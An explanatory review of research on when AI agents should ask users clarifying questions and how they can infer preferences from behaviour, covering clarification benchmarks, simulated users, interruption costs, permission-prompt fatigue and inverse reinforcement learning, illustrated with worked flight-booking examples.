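The four models tested rarely managed this. With some facts hidden, their first plans were unworkable on 58% to 98% of tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when they had all the facts. The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the twins. The fourth, GLM-5.3 Flash, asked almost nothing. On the 17 larger tasks for which the software could prove the best answer, GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11 questions per task but uncovered only 37% of the facts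 that mattered and 39% of the twins, so it apparently couldn't tell which questions to ask.

Ask2Decide is harder than many real conversations because the operator answers only questions about specific things. An agent that asks "Is there anything else I should know?" learns nothing, while a real dispatcher might well mention the vehicle that has to be back early. Tang and colleagues made this rule because an agent could otherwise collect every fact with one question. Three of the four models were also "Flash" versions, which developers design for speed and low cost, so larger models may do better.

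Feedback hid much of the effect of asking too few questions. After an operator rejected a plan, the agent could revise it up to twice, and GLM-5.3 Flash's average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 even though it had hardly asked anything. An agent that has already bought a ticket can't correct its mistake this way.

Agents that search the web have a similar weakness. *AI search agents don't fail at searching*, an article in The Decoder, describes a benchmark from Tencent and Tsinghua University on which agents failed mainly because they didn't ask the user what an ambiguous query meant. Searching again often worked less well than guessing.

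### Preferences that surface during the task

The facts in Ask2Decide are fixed before the conversation starts. *ACCORD* (2026) tests shopping and travel agents on four kinds of preference, some of which change or appear along the way. Examples for a traveller might be:

- a firm preference that she hasn't mentioned, such as a direct flight
- a flexible one that she would give up if necessary, such as a particular airline
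- an impossible one, such as a budget below every available fare, which the agent has to renegotiate
- a triggered one, such as checked luggage, which she realises she wants only when the agent mentions a fare that includes it

Like CoShop, the benchmark includes preferences that an agent can't discover with a direct question. The agents also have to search and make the purchase or booking. The strongest of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied every preference in at most 29% of shopping scenarios and 21% of travel scenarios. This standard is demanding because a travel scenario has about 11 preferences and missing one counts as failure.

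In shopping, the models scored 0.71 to 0.84 out of 1 on firm preferences but only 0.09 to 0.30 on triggered ones. In travel, impossible preferences were about as hard as triggered ones. If an agent never tells Ana that her budget is too low, it can't find out how far she would raise it.

Prompting the models to state, before every action, whether they had an unresolved doubt to raise with the user did little to help. The stronger models behaved much as before, and some weaker ones asked so many questions that they ran out of turns. DeepSeek-V3.2's completion rate on travel tasks fell from 100% to 57%. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may score higher.

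### Why simulated users can flatter an agent

Nearly all these results depend on language models playing the user, because testing every agent on real people would be slow and expensive. A simulated user's instructions state its preferences. It doesn't get bored, and it tends to give full, cooperative answers, as developers train language models to do.

Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions, with the hidden facts in view. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, often saying only that the plan was wrong. An ordinary simulated operator left the fact out only 7% of the time. It usually volunteered the missing information, so an agent that had asked poor questions could still recover.

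The effect on the agent's results was less simple:

| Operator | First plan unworkable | Final plan unworkable |
|---|---|---|
| People | 32.9% | 7.6% |
| Ordinary simulated operator | 48.5% | 6.1% |

With the simulated operator, the agent made worse first plans but recovered from more of its mistakes. The difference between the final plans is small enough that it could be due to chance. In this experiment, the simulation may have made the agent look better at recovering from mistakes, but not at asking questions. Tang and colleagues cite other comparisons in which simulated users were too cooperative and inflated agents' success rates.

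An overly helpful simulated user does more harm in training, because the model learns to rely on that help. Deng, Li and colleagues found that if the simulated customer revealed its goal in reply to any vague question, the clarifier could earn its reward without learning to ask useful questions. They switched to a stricter customer that gave details only in reply to specific, relevant questions.

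Impatient users are hard to simulate realistically. Pranav and colleagues trained one version of their assistant on simulated users who stopped answering after a random number of questions, but it did no better with impatient users than the version trained on patient ones. Real people, rather than stopping at random, answered fewer questions from the better assistant, perhaps because they felt they had already told it enough.

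Tang and colleagues instead based a simulated operator on their recordings of people. It copies how long people's replies are, how many facts they give at once and how often they reject a plan without explaining why. It left out the correcting fact 48% of the time, close to the 43% for people. But the people it copies were playing a role, with notes to read from and a tool that checked each plan, so it can imitate someone who knows a fact and doesn't mention it, but not someone like Ana, who may still be working out whether she minds a stop.

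## What questions cost the people who answer them

Unlike simulated users, people get tired of questions. The calculations for Ana's flight subtracted a fixed number of points for each question, such as 6, but the burden on a real person depends on what she is doing when the question arrives. Questions can also make her answer later ones less carefully and change how closely she checks the agent's work.

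### Time and interruption

Answering a question is often quick, but getting back to work afterwards can take a while. In *On the need for attention-aware systems*, Bailey and Konstan (2006) gave 50 people a series of short computer tasks, such as adding numbers or reading a passage. The participants also had to pick headlines for news summaries and make stock-market decisions. Half of them got this extra work in the middle of a task, and the other half got it between tasks. Those interrupted mid-task took 3% to 27% longer over the main tasks, made twice as many errors and reported 31% to 106% more annoyance.

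Some moments within a task are also better for interruptions than others. Iqbal and Bailey (2005), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments*, used earlier measurements of pupil size to find the points where people's mental workload was lowest and highest. In a route-planning task, the best moment came after people had filled in the details of both routes and before they chose one. The worst came between recalling a figure and typing it in. The 12 participants took an average of 2.1 seconds to resume work after an interruption at the best moments, and 6.7 seconds at the worst. The best and worst moments were usually only a few seconds apart, so an agent could wait for a better moment with little delay.

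The evidence from real offices is less clear. *Resumption Lag at Interruptible Timing might not be short in Actual Environment* found that office workers took longer to resume when they were interrupted while switching applications, the opposite of the laboratory result. Time can also be a poor measure of the burden. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, an experiment by Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), people finished interrupted tasks faster, with no difference in quality, but felt more stress, frustration and time pressure. An agent that looked only at how long Ana's work took would miss the strain its questions put on her. Still, the advice to wait for a break has some support from the field. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), a five-day study of professional programmers, participants often dismissed or ignored an assistant that stepped in mid-task.

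Bailey and Konstan's tasks lasted about 30 seconds, so the delays they measured were short, between one and eight seconds. Complex work can take much longer to resume. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites recovery times of 10 to 15 minutes for programmers fixing bugs and 30 to 60 minutes for those working on architecture or security. An agent can partly predict these differences. The survey *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017) reports that a model based on the structure of people's tasks predicted how disruptive an interruption would be with 56% to 77% accuracy.

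### How many questions people will answer

In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020) had 101 paid crowd workers read a product description and then help a system find that product by answering its questions with "yes", "no" or "not sure". In one version, the system corrected wrong answers before using them, and people answered 11.4 questions on average, with a median of 7. In the other, it used the answers uncorrected, and the average was 21 and the median 14.

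These figures don't show how many questions people are willing to answer. In the first version, 77% stopped because they had found the product and 14% because they were tired. In the second, wrong answers misdirected the search, and 34% stopped because they were tired and 22% because the questions seemed irrelevant. Each answer took about seven seconds in the first version, so people typically spent less than a minute answering questions in a conversation. *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* (2020) found similar tolerance among 21 crowd workers, 71% of whom said they would answer between 10 and 20 questions.

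But these people were paid to answer and could see the list of products change after every reply, while Ana has other things to do. Schnabel, Ramos and Amershi (2020) note in *Who doesn't like dinosaurs?* that people mostly skip or ignore the questionnaires and settings pages that services use to learn their tastes. Microsoft advises designers to keep such questions short, make them optional if possible and use them sparingly.

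### Questions in everyday use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. An agent that asks when it is unsure would show this pattern, but Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments and may ask some unnecessary questions.

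Only 13% of Claude Code's stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. In 35% it offered the user a choice between approaches, which the user often couldn't have settled in advance without knowing the options. Claude Code may also have asked too little at times. When users interrupted it, 32% of the time they were supplying missing technical context or correcting it, and a question might have prevented some of those interruptions. (A Claude model sorted the stops and interruptions into these categories.)

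Experienced users also supervised the agent differently from new users. People who had used it for 750 sessions let it run without approving individual actions in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. They also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic takes this to mean that people move from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. The differences may also arise because experienced users attempt harder tasks, or because people who stay for 750 sessions worked differently from the start.

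### Approving without reading

Permission prompts are a particularly repetitive kind of question. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of them. Most of the commands were probably safe, so this rate doesn't prove that users were careless. The article also describes a better test, an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. At some point in each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

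The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, but that doesn't easily explain why they caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session. Anthropic also had a reason to publicise the result, since it was replacing most prompts with an automatic check.

An agent learns very little from approvals like these. Suppose one command in 100 is dangerous, and users approve every safe command but reject 13.6% of the dangerous ones. By Bayes' rule, an approval lowers the probability that a command is dangerous only from 1% to 0.87%. If users reject 5% of the dangerous commands, the probability falls only to 0.95%.

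An agent that learns from approvals could also mistake a habit for a preference. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. If Ana has approved ten refundable fares in a row, she may prefer them, or she may have stopped reading the prompts.

Doctors have a similar problem with software warnings, which they can start to ignore when they see too many. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible causes: doctors may be overloaded, or they may have stopped noticing an alert they have seen many times. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites research in which clinicians' acceptance of alerts fell by about 30% with each additional alert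 during a patient's visit, and by 10% when repeated alerts increased by 5%.

For an agent, repetition may do more harm than the number of questions. In the product searches, 12% to 17% of answers contradicted the product description, but Zou and colleagues found no clear rise in that share as a conversation went on. A few questions drew wrong answers almost every time, so confusing questions were probably a bigger problem than fatigue. The search questions asked about different features, whereas permission prompts look much alike. The comparison is imperfect because the shoppers could stop as soon as they got tired. Claude Code's users still rejected 39% of the plans it presented, so they hadn't stopped paying attention altogether, which is one argument for sometimes showing people a draft instead of asking a question.

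### Checking the result less closely

Even a good question that Ana answers carefully can affect what she does next. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as planning a trip to New York, finding a flat or buying a smart lock. Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a stated requirement with a preference that the scenario left open. For example, the lock had to be installed within a week, but participants could prefer to install it themselves or have someone else do it.

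Half the participants received a recommendation straight away, and the other half received one after answering two questions about their preferences. Everyone made three decisions. One of the three recommendations met all the requirements, and the other two each broke one. For example, a participant who wanted to install the lock herself might be recommended a model she could install but that would take two weeks to arrive. She could spot the mistake by comparing the recommendation with the list of requirements, which stayed on the screen.

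| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions felt that the assistant understood them better, were more satisfied with it, and reported less need to double-check its recommendations. They were more willing to accept correct recommendations, which is a benefit, and they requested fewer changes based on their own preferences. But they became no better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and faulty recommendations was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them.

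Most of the extra mistakes people accepted were on topics the assistant had asked about. Among people who answered questions, 60% accepted a recommendation when the mistake was on one of those topics, compared with 43% when it was on the remaining topic. They were also less likely to point out a mistake on a topic they had discussed (23% against 37%). Once people had settled who would install the lock, they may have felt that everything about the installation was settled, including the deadline.

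Several other differences between the two groups were not statistically significant. People who had answered questions didn't trust the assistant significantly more. They opened the sources for 37% of recommendations, against 46% in the other group, and described the fault in 30% of faulty cases, against 38%. When the researchers revealed the faults at the end, they said they had noticed 40% of them, against 50%. All three differences point towards less checking, but in a study of this size they could be due to chance.

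The experiment also can't show whether the questions themselves made people less careful, because participants who answered them also got a recommendation that fitted their preferences, while the others got one based on random choices. People might relax because they were asked what they wanted or because the recommendation looked right, and Zheng and colleagues say their data don't separate these explanations. A study could separate them by giving some people a personalised recommendation without asking them anything. The decisions were also hypothetical, and Ana might read more carefully before paying for a flight.

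### Why a fixed price is too simple

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, replace the fixed price with one that depends on the question. The cost of a question q is

cost(q) = 1 + e(q) + w(q)

Here e is the effort of reading the question and w is how avoidable the question is. A language model scores both from 0 to 1. A clear question that only the user can answer counts as about 1, while a confusing one about something the agent could have looked up counts as close to 3. People compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions, and when they saw a difference in effort, they agreed with this measure 75% of the time about which conversation took more.

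The researchers then tested eight models on customer-service tasks with simulated users. The costs below are on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Rule for asking | Task score | Attention cost |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 49.4 | 29.5 |
| Ask only if the expected information passes a threshold | 47.4 | 30.7 |
| Limit of one to three questions | 44.7 | 13.7 |
| Same limit, with questions checked against earlier answers | 43.9 | 12.0 |

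A simple limit more than halved the burden on the people answering and kept about 90% of the score. The threshold, a version of the value-of-information approach, didn't reduce the burden at all, though a stricter one might have done better.

But an agent shouldn't simply subtract this cost from a question's expected value. If Ana has already answered a question, asking it again has little or no expected value, so also penalizing it as avoidable would count the same fault twice. The measure also adds up the cost of each question separately, and it doesn't account for whether Ana is in the middle of something or how the question affects her later answers and her checking.

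Those effects can be large. Suppose Ana would normally answer the question about her flight correctly 95% of the time, but a string of trivial questions has lowered that to 80%. If the agent starts out 70% sure that she wants the cheap flight, the value of asking falls from 15 points to 6. The trivial questions have therefore lost her 9 points, on top of the time she spent on them. If the burden of answering is also 6 points, the one useful question is no longer worth asking.

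Less careful checking matters most when a mistake would be serious. Suppose one itinerary in ten breaks a requirement that Ana has stated, such as arriving before dinner, and that asking about the flight raises the chance that she accepts such an itinerary from 39% to 60%. Those were the experiment's rates when the assistant asked no questions and when the fault was on a topic it had asked about. If Ana loses 60 points by accepting a faulty itinerary, the expected loss from asking is 0.1 × 0.21 × 60, or about 1.3 points. If she would miss something important and lose 600, the expected loss is about 12.6 points, which is more than the 12 she stood to gain from a reliable answer with 6 points deducted for asking. The agent can avoid much of this loss and still ask the question if, as Zheng and colleagues suggest, it does extra checks of its own on the topics it has asked about.

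## Inferring preferences from what a person does

Ana's past bookings are evidence about her next one, and the agent can use them without interrupting her. Suppose that on three earlier trips she paid more for a direct flight when a cheaper one with a stop was available. The agent initially estimated a 30% chance that she prefers direct flights. These bookings should raise that estimate, but how much depends on how reliably Ana books the flight she prefers.

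### Working backwards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function that a person's behaviour serves, given that behaviour and a model of their situation. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and finds the behaviour that earns the most reward. Stuart Russell defined the problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng gave the first machine-learning algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) trace an earlier engineering version to 1964, when Rudolf Kalman posed the inverse problem for control systems and solved it for systems with one input.

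The model of the situation describes the states a person can be in, the actions available in each state and how likely each action is to lead to each new state. Looking at a page of fares is one state, and buying a ticket is an action that leads to another. The agent needs the probabilities because people don't always get the outcome they aimed for. If Ana books a tight connection and misses it, the agent shouldn't conclude that she wanted to spend the night in Frankfurt. Ana's observed behaviour is a sample of her policy, which is her rule for choosing an action in each state.

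Learning a reward function, rather than copying the user's policy, helps an agent choose in new situations. If Ana has always taken the 9:40 direct flight to Madrid, a copied policy is no help on a route with no 9:40 flight, but a reward function that favours direct flights and mid-morning departures applies to any route.

Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. The simplest gives every outcome a reward of zero, which makes every policy optimal, including the one Ana followed. It fits her three direct bookings, but it would have fit three cheap ones equally well. Ng and Russell dealt with this problem by choosing the reward function that makes the observed policy look better than the alternatives by as much as possible. If rewards can range from 0 to 1, this rule gives the direct flight 1 and the cheap one 0. That rules out the all-zero function, but it also makes Ana's preference as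 strong as the scale allows, and her bookings don't show that her preference is that strong.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that an agent should consider many possible reward functions instead of settling on one. In one of their examples, a person keeps returning to the same few states, and a high reward in any one of three states would explain it. Their method starts with a prior over reward functions and updates it with Bayes' rule after each observed action. Observing more behaviour narrows the possibilities, but some ambiguity remains no matter how much the agent observes.

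The agent then has to act on a set of reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir proved that it does best, on average, by planning for their probability-weighted mean, which can differ from planning for the most probable one. Suppose there is a 60% chance that Ana prefers the cheap flight by 10 points and a 40% chance that she prefers the direct one by 60. An agent planning for the most probable reward function would choose the cheap flight, but one planning for the mean would choose the direct flight, because 0.4 × 60 is more than 0.6 × 10.

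### How reliably people choose what they prefer

To use Bayes' rule, the agent needs the probability that Ana would book a direct flight if she preferred it, and the probability that she would book one anyway if she didn't. The usual source is the Boltzmann choice model, which assumes that people choose better options more often, but not always. The probability of choosing option c from a set C is

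P(c) = exp(β × U(c)) / Σ_{c′ in C} exp(β × U(c′))

where U is the person's utility function and β measures how consistently she chooses the better option. When β is 0, she chooses at random. As β grows, she makes fewer mistakes, and in the limit she always picks the best option. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model that Lai and colleagues used for emails, with each option's strength equal to exp(β × U).

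The probabilities depend only on differences in utility, so adding 10 to every option's utility leaves them unchanged. Large mistakes are rarer than small ones. If β is 1, Ana picks the worse of two flights 27% of the time when their utilities differ by one unit, and 5% of the time when they differ by three.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a reason for using this formula. Suppose the agent knows only that a person's choices fall short of the best available by a certain amount on average. The Boltzmann model is the distribution that fits this fact and assumes nothing else about how the person chooses. Each value of β corresponds to one average shortfall. If two flights are one unit apart, Ana loses an average of 0.27 units per choice when β is 1 and 0.12 when β is 2.

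### Ana's three direct flights

If β = 1 and the flight Ana prefers is worth one unit more to her than the other, she books it with probability e / (e + 1), or about 73%. She therefore books a direct flight 73% of the time if she prefers direct flights, and 27% of the time if she prefers cheap ones. Each direct booking multiplies the odds that she prefers direct flights by the ratio of these probabilities, which is e, or about 2.7.

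The agent starts with odds of 3 to 7, or 0.43, in favour of direct flights. The odds rise to 1.16 after one direct booking (a probability of 0.54), 3.17 after two (0.76) and 8.61 after three (0.90).

These bookings also change the value of asking her. A reliable answer was worth 18 points when the agent had only its prior. After one direct booking, it is worth about 28 because the agent is then almost evenly split. Its value falls to about 14 after two direct bookings and about 6 after three. If asking a question deducts 6 points, it is barely worthwhile after three direct bookings, and after a fourth the agent would do better to book without asking.

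The result depends heavily on β:

| β | Chance that Ana books the flight she prefers | Probability that she prefers direct flights, after three direct bookings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 66% |
| 1 | 73% | 90% |
| 2 | 88% | 99% |

An agent that sets β too high will treat a few hurried bookings as near-proof of what the user prefers. The right value also depends on the units of utility, because the formula uses only the product of β and the utility difference. On the scale where the right flight is worth 100 points and the wrong one 40, β would have to be 1/60 to give the same results. If β stayed at 1, the agent would be almost certain of the user's preference after a single booking.

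The calculation also assumes that Ana's preference stayed the same across the three trips and that she had a choice each time. If no cheap flight was available for one trip, she would have booked the direct flight whatever she preferred. That booking wouldn't be evidence of her preference, and the probability should be 0.76 instead of 0.90. Purchase records rarely include the options the buyer turned down, so an agent that has only Ana's receipts could easily count such a booking as evidence.

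### Long sequences of actions

Booking a flight can be a single choice, but much of what people do is a long series of small ones, as when a driver crossing a city chooses which way to go at every junction. To model such a series, Ramachandran and Amir apply the Boltzmann model to each action separately, scoring it by the total reward the person could expect if she took that action and then behaved optimally.

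*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) shows that modelling a person's choices one at a time can make equally good routes unequally likely. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B. One leaves A on its own road, while the other two share a road out of A and split later. The model predicts that the driver takes each road out of A half the time. The first route therefore gets a probability of 50% and the other two get 25% each, although the driver has no reason to favour the first. On the way back, the roads branch in different places, so the probabilities change.

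Maximum-entropy IRL avoids this by applying the Boltzmann model to whole paths:

P(path) = exp(θ · f(path)) / Z

Here f(path) lists the path's features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. The weights θ give the reward for each feature, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The three routes now get a third each. The name comes from a principle of statistics. Of all the distributions whose average features match the observed ones, this one has the highest entropy, so it includes only the preferences needed to fit the data.

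To learn the weights θ, the program compares the observed features with the ones its current weights predict. If drivers average six miles of motorway per trip and the model predicts four, the program raises the weight on motorways and repeats the comparison until the two match. A city has too many routes to list, so the program works backwards from the destination, adding up the value of all the ways to continue from each point.

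Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose satellite-navigation records covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. They described the roads with 22 features, learned the weights from a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points:

| Method | Average share of the route predicted | Trips at least 90% predicted |
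|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Boltzmann model for each action (better of two versions) | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Most of the improvement over the fastest route came from learning preferences at all. Treating the path as a whole added about one percentage point on the first measure and two on the second. The researchers learned one set of weights for all 25 drivers, so the experiment shows that behaviour can reveal what a group tends to like. They suggest that the same method could learn a single driver's tastes, but they didn't test this.

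### Corrections, instructions and the off switch

An agent can also learn from behaviour other than demonstrations. Ana might edit its draft itinerary, tell it to avoid Frankfurt or stop it halfway through a purchase. Jeon and colleagues call all of these reward-rational choices and treat them as choices that the Boltzmann model can describe. To interpret one, the agent needs to know what else the person could have done. It also needs a way to translate each possible action into an outcome, because a utility function gives a value to a flight but not to a sentence or a button press.

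For Ana, the translation might look like this:

| What Ana does | What she could have done instead | What the agent infers |
|---|---|---|
| Books a flight herself | Book any other flight on offer | Hers was probably the best for her |
| Picks one of two flights on the screen | Pick the other | She probably prefers the one she picked |
| Changes the departure time in a draft | Make a different change, or none | The new itinerary is probably better than the other edits would have been |
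| Writes "avoid Frankfurt" | Give a different instruction | Flights that avoid Frankfurt are probably better for her on average |
| Stops the agent before it pays | Let it go on | No ticket for now is probably better than that ticket |

Stopping the agent is also evidence of what Ana wants, although it is the least obvious case. Suppose the agent is about to buy the cheap flight when she stops it. Let the right flight be worth 1 to her, the wrong one 0 and an unfinished booking 0.5, with β at 1. She would stop the purchase 62% of the time if she preferred the direct flight and 38% of the time if she preferred the cheap one, so the stop raises the probability that she prefers the direct flight from 30% to 41%. This is weaker evidence than if she had booked a direct flight herself, which would have raised the probability to 54%, but an agent that halted and tried the same purchase again the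 next day would be ignoring that evidence.

Considering what else a person could have said also keeps an agent from taking instructions too literally. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by never moving. But if the person had wanted it to stay still, she would probably have told it to, so the robot can infer that she wants it to go somewhere by another route. An agent can also misread praise if it ignores what the person expected. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded and punished a learner according to how well it did compared with what they expected. If Ana gives a thumbs-up to a flight with a two-hour stop, it may be because she expected a six-hour one.

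An agent can combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate β for each, provided they are independent given Ana's preferences. It can also learn from which kind of feedback she chose. If she stopped the agent when she could have corrected the draft with one click, the draft was probably too far off to be worth correcting.

A weakness of this approach is that the agent often has to guess what alternatives the person considered. It knows which flight Ana turned down if it showed her two, but when she edits a draft, it has to assume which other edits she considered. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption can lead to wrong conclusions about a person's preferences. Their framework shows how to calculate what behaviour implies about preferences, but it doesn't establish whether real people choose their corrections and instructions the way it assumes.

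### Evidence in the state of the world

An agent can sometimes learn from behaviour it never saw. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) observe in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that people have usually arranged a place to suit themselves before a robot arrives. In their main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in its way. Alice has been walking around the room and could easily have broken the vase, but it is intact, so she has probably been taking care not to break it.

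For a given reward function, the algorithm calculates how likely each sequence of actions Alice could have taken in the past would be. It adds up the probabilities of all the sequences that leave the room as the robot finds it, and searches for the reward function that makes this total highest. The robot combines that reward function with the one for its task.

In small simulated worlds, this helped a robot find useful things to do as well as avoid damage. A robot with no instructions found apples in a basket near some trees, inferred that Alice wanted apples and picked more. In another world, a toy train was running and one of two batteries was missing. The robot inferred that Alice had used the missing battery to keep the train going, and used the other one for the same purpose. It did neither task under two simpler methods that penalised it for changing its surroundings. Shah and colleagues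 aren't sure that acting on such inferences is always desirable, because a robot might carry out an inferred task instead of the one it was given.

The method failed when the vase was far from any route Alice would have taken. That vase would have stayed intact whatever her reward function was, so the robot learned nothing about it and broke it. Oddly, the robot avoided the vase when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then had to consider routes on which the vase would have been in her way.

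An office agent would face the same problem. If Ana's calendar has no meetings before ten even though colleagues often propose nine o'clock, she has probably been declining them. If nobody proposes nine o'clock, her empty mornings aren't evidence of what she likes. The agent can't distinguish these cases from the calendar alone. It needs to know what would have happened if she had done nothing. Shah and colleagues gave their robots this knowledge in advance, along with a list of the features that might matter.

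*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) relaxed the second requirement by having the system learn the features itself. On simulated robots, the system recovered fairly good behaviour from a small number of states produced by a skilled policy, but the paper concluded that such states can't completely replace other information about the reward. Rewards inferred from them also tend to favour leaving things as they are, while people usually request a change. Shah and colleagues added the inferred reward function to the one for the request, with a weight to balance them, and suggested that a robot might do better to tell the person about the conflict and ask.

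### What the wording of a request adds

People often choose by describing what they want, and their wording can be evidence of their preferences, as can the choice itself. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a customer who says "I'd like the JetBlue flight". Suppose that flight is also the expensive one. She mentioned the airline and not the price, which suggests that the airline mattered to her, and she may well prefer to pay less when the airline is the same. An agent that looked only at which flight she chose might instead conclude that she likes expensive JetBlue flights.

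Lin and colleagues model the speaker as having two aims, to get the right flight now and to describe her preferences in a way that will help later. If u is what she says, θ her preferences and M the set of flights on offer, then

P(u | θ, M) = α × P_action(u | θ, M) + (1 − α) × P_reward(u | θ)

The first part is the probability that she would choose these words to pick out the best flight on the list. The second is the probability that she would choose them to describe her tastes, whatever is on the list. The parameter α, which the researchers set to 0.5, balances the two. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to infer her preferences from her words.

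To test this, they paired up online workers for a flight-booking game. One played a customer and received a set of preferences over eight features, such as airline, price and number of stops. The other played the assistant, who saw three flights per round and could either guess the customer's favourite or ask for a description. Wrong guesses cost both players points, so customers had a reason to give descriptions that would be useful in later rounds. The researchers then gave the customers' messages to their model and measured how often the preferences it inferred picked out the right flight from three new ones:

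| Evidence used | Right flight picked |
|---|---|
| Flight that the customer described | 52.8% |
| Wording | 57.8% |
| Both | 59.1% |

Random guessing would get 33%, and knowing three of the eight preferences perfectly would get 60%. The wording was most useful in the first rounds, when customers mentioned the features they felt most strongly about. Later, they tended to mention the same features again, whereas each new choice of flight added some information about all eight preferences.

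Combining the two sources added only 1.3 percentage points to the result from the wording alone, partly because a description may be just a convenient label. If Ana writes "the direct one", she may care about avoiding a stop, or "direct" may be the quickest way to tell two flights apart. The fixed α of 0.5 treats every message as the same mixture of the two. If the model could have used the better source in each round, it would have reached 62.9%.

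The game probably made the wording more informative than it would be in practice. Customers earned points for being understood, and the researchers tested the model on the 91 highest-scoring games out of 813. Customers also described preferences from a list, so they didn't have to work out what they wanted. But the model used BERT, a small language model from 2018, to interpret the messages, and a current model would probably misinterpret fewer of them.

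### Choosing which comparison to show

An agent can prompt useful behaviour rather than wait for it. In active reward learning, it picks which options to show the person so that her choice will be as informative as possible. Jeon and colleagues trace versions of this to Rachel Holladay and colleagues, who used the Boltzmann model to generate comparisons in 2016, and to Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues, who had the system construct the options from scratch in 2017.

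Suppose the agent is estimating how much Ana would pay to avoid a stop, and considers €20, €60, €100 and €140 equally likely. It can offer her a direct flight and a cheaper one with a stop, and choose the price difference. If she answers reliably, the agent would learn nothing from a €10 difference, because she would take the direct flight in all four cases. A €30 difference separates €20 from the three higher values and gives 0.81 bits of information, while an €80 difference splits the four values in half and gives 1 bit. Allowing for mistakes with a β of 0.05 per euro lowers these gains to 0.27 and 0.44 bits, but €80 is still the better comparison.

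An agent can use the same calculation to choose which kind of feedback to ask for. Jeon and colleagues simulated a learner that could ask for either a demonstration or a comparison, up to ten times, in small grid worlds where the reward depended on the colours of the squares. Demonstrations were best at first because each one rules out many reward functions, and comparisons became best later, when only fine distinctions were left to settle. Two earlier teams had picked this order by hand, one for planning a robot's movements and one for Atari games. But the simulated person never made a mistake, and the simulation treated a demonstration as no more effort than a comparison. To give a demonstration, Ana would have to book the flight herself, which is the job she wanted to hand over.

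As with questions, a less informative comparison can be more valuable. Suppose the direct flight to Lisbon costs only €30 more today. Avoiding a stop is worth €80 to Ana on average, so the agent would book the direct flight without asking. If it showed her the €80 comparison and she chose the stop, avoiding one would still be worth €20 or €60 to her, or €40 on average. The agent would book the direct flight anyway, so the €80 comparison is worth nothing today. The €30 comparison is less informative, but in the one case out of four where avoiding a stop is worth only €20 to her, it would leave her €10 better off. It is worth showing if the interruption costs her less than €2.50.

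## Why behaviour alone does not settle what a person wants

Three direct bookings raised the agent's estimate that Ana prefers direct flights from 30% to 90%. With a few more, it might seem, the agent would never have to ask her. The argument for replacing questions with inference goes like this:

1. Ana chose each flight herself, from options she knew about.
2. The agent knows how her choices depend on her preferences.
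3. Only one preference fits her choices, or every preference that fits them calls for the same booking.
4. What she chooses is what she wants when she thinks about it.

If all four claims are true, a question adds nothing. But each can be false, and collecting more data often doesn't help.

### When the flight was not Ana's choice

Suppose Ana's employer requires staff to fly direct. She would have taken those three direct flights whatever she preferred, so they are not evidence of her taste, and the probability that she prefers direct flights goes back to 30%. Even the possibility of such a rule weakens the evidence. If the agent initially assigns a 10% probability to a rule, the three bookings should raise the probability that she prefers direct flights to only 62%. If it initially assigns 50%, they should raise it to only 37%. In that second case, the bookings should also raise the probability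 of a rule from 50% to 88%, because a rule would guarantee direct flights.

Ana may have booked a direct flight for reasons other than preferring one. She may have repeated her last itinerary out of habit. The booking site may have hidden flights with stops unless she changed a filter, so she never saw the cheaper ones. Or she may have been travelling with a colleague who refuses to change planes.

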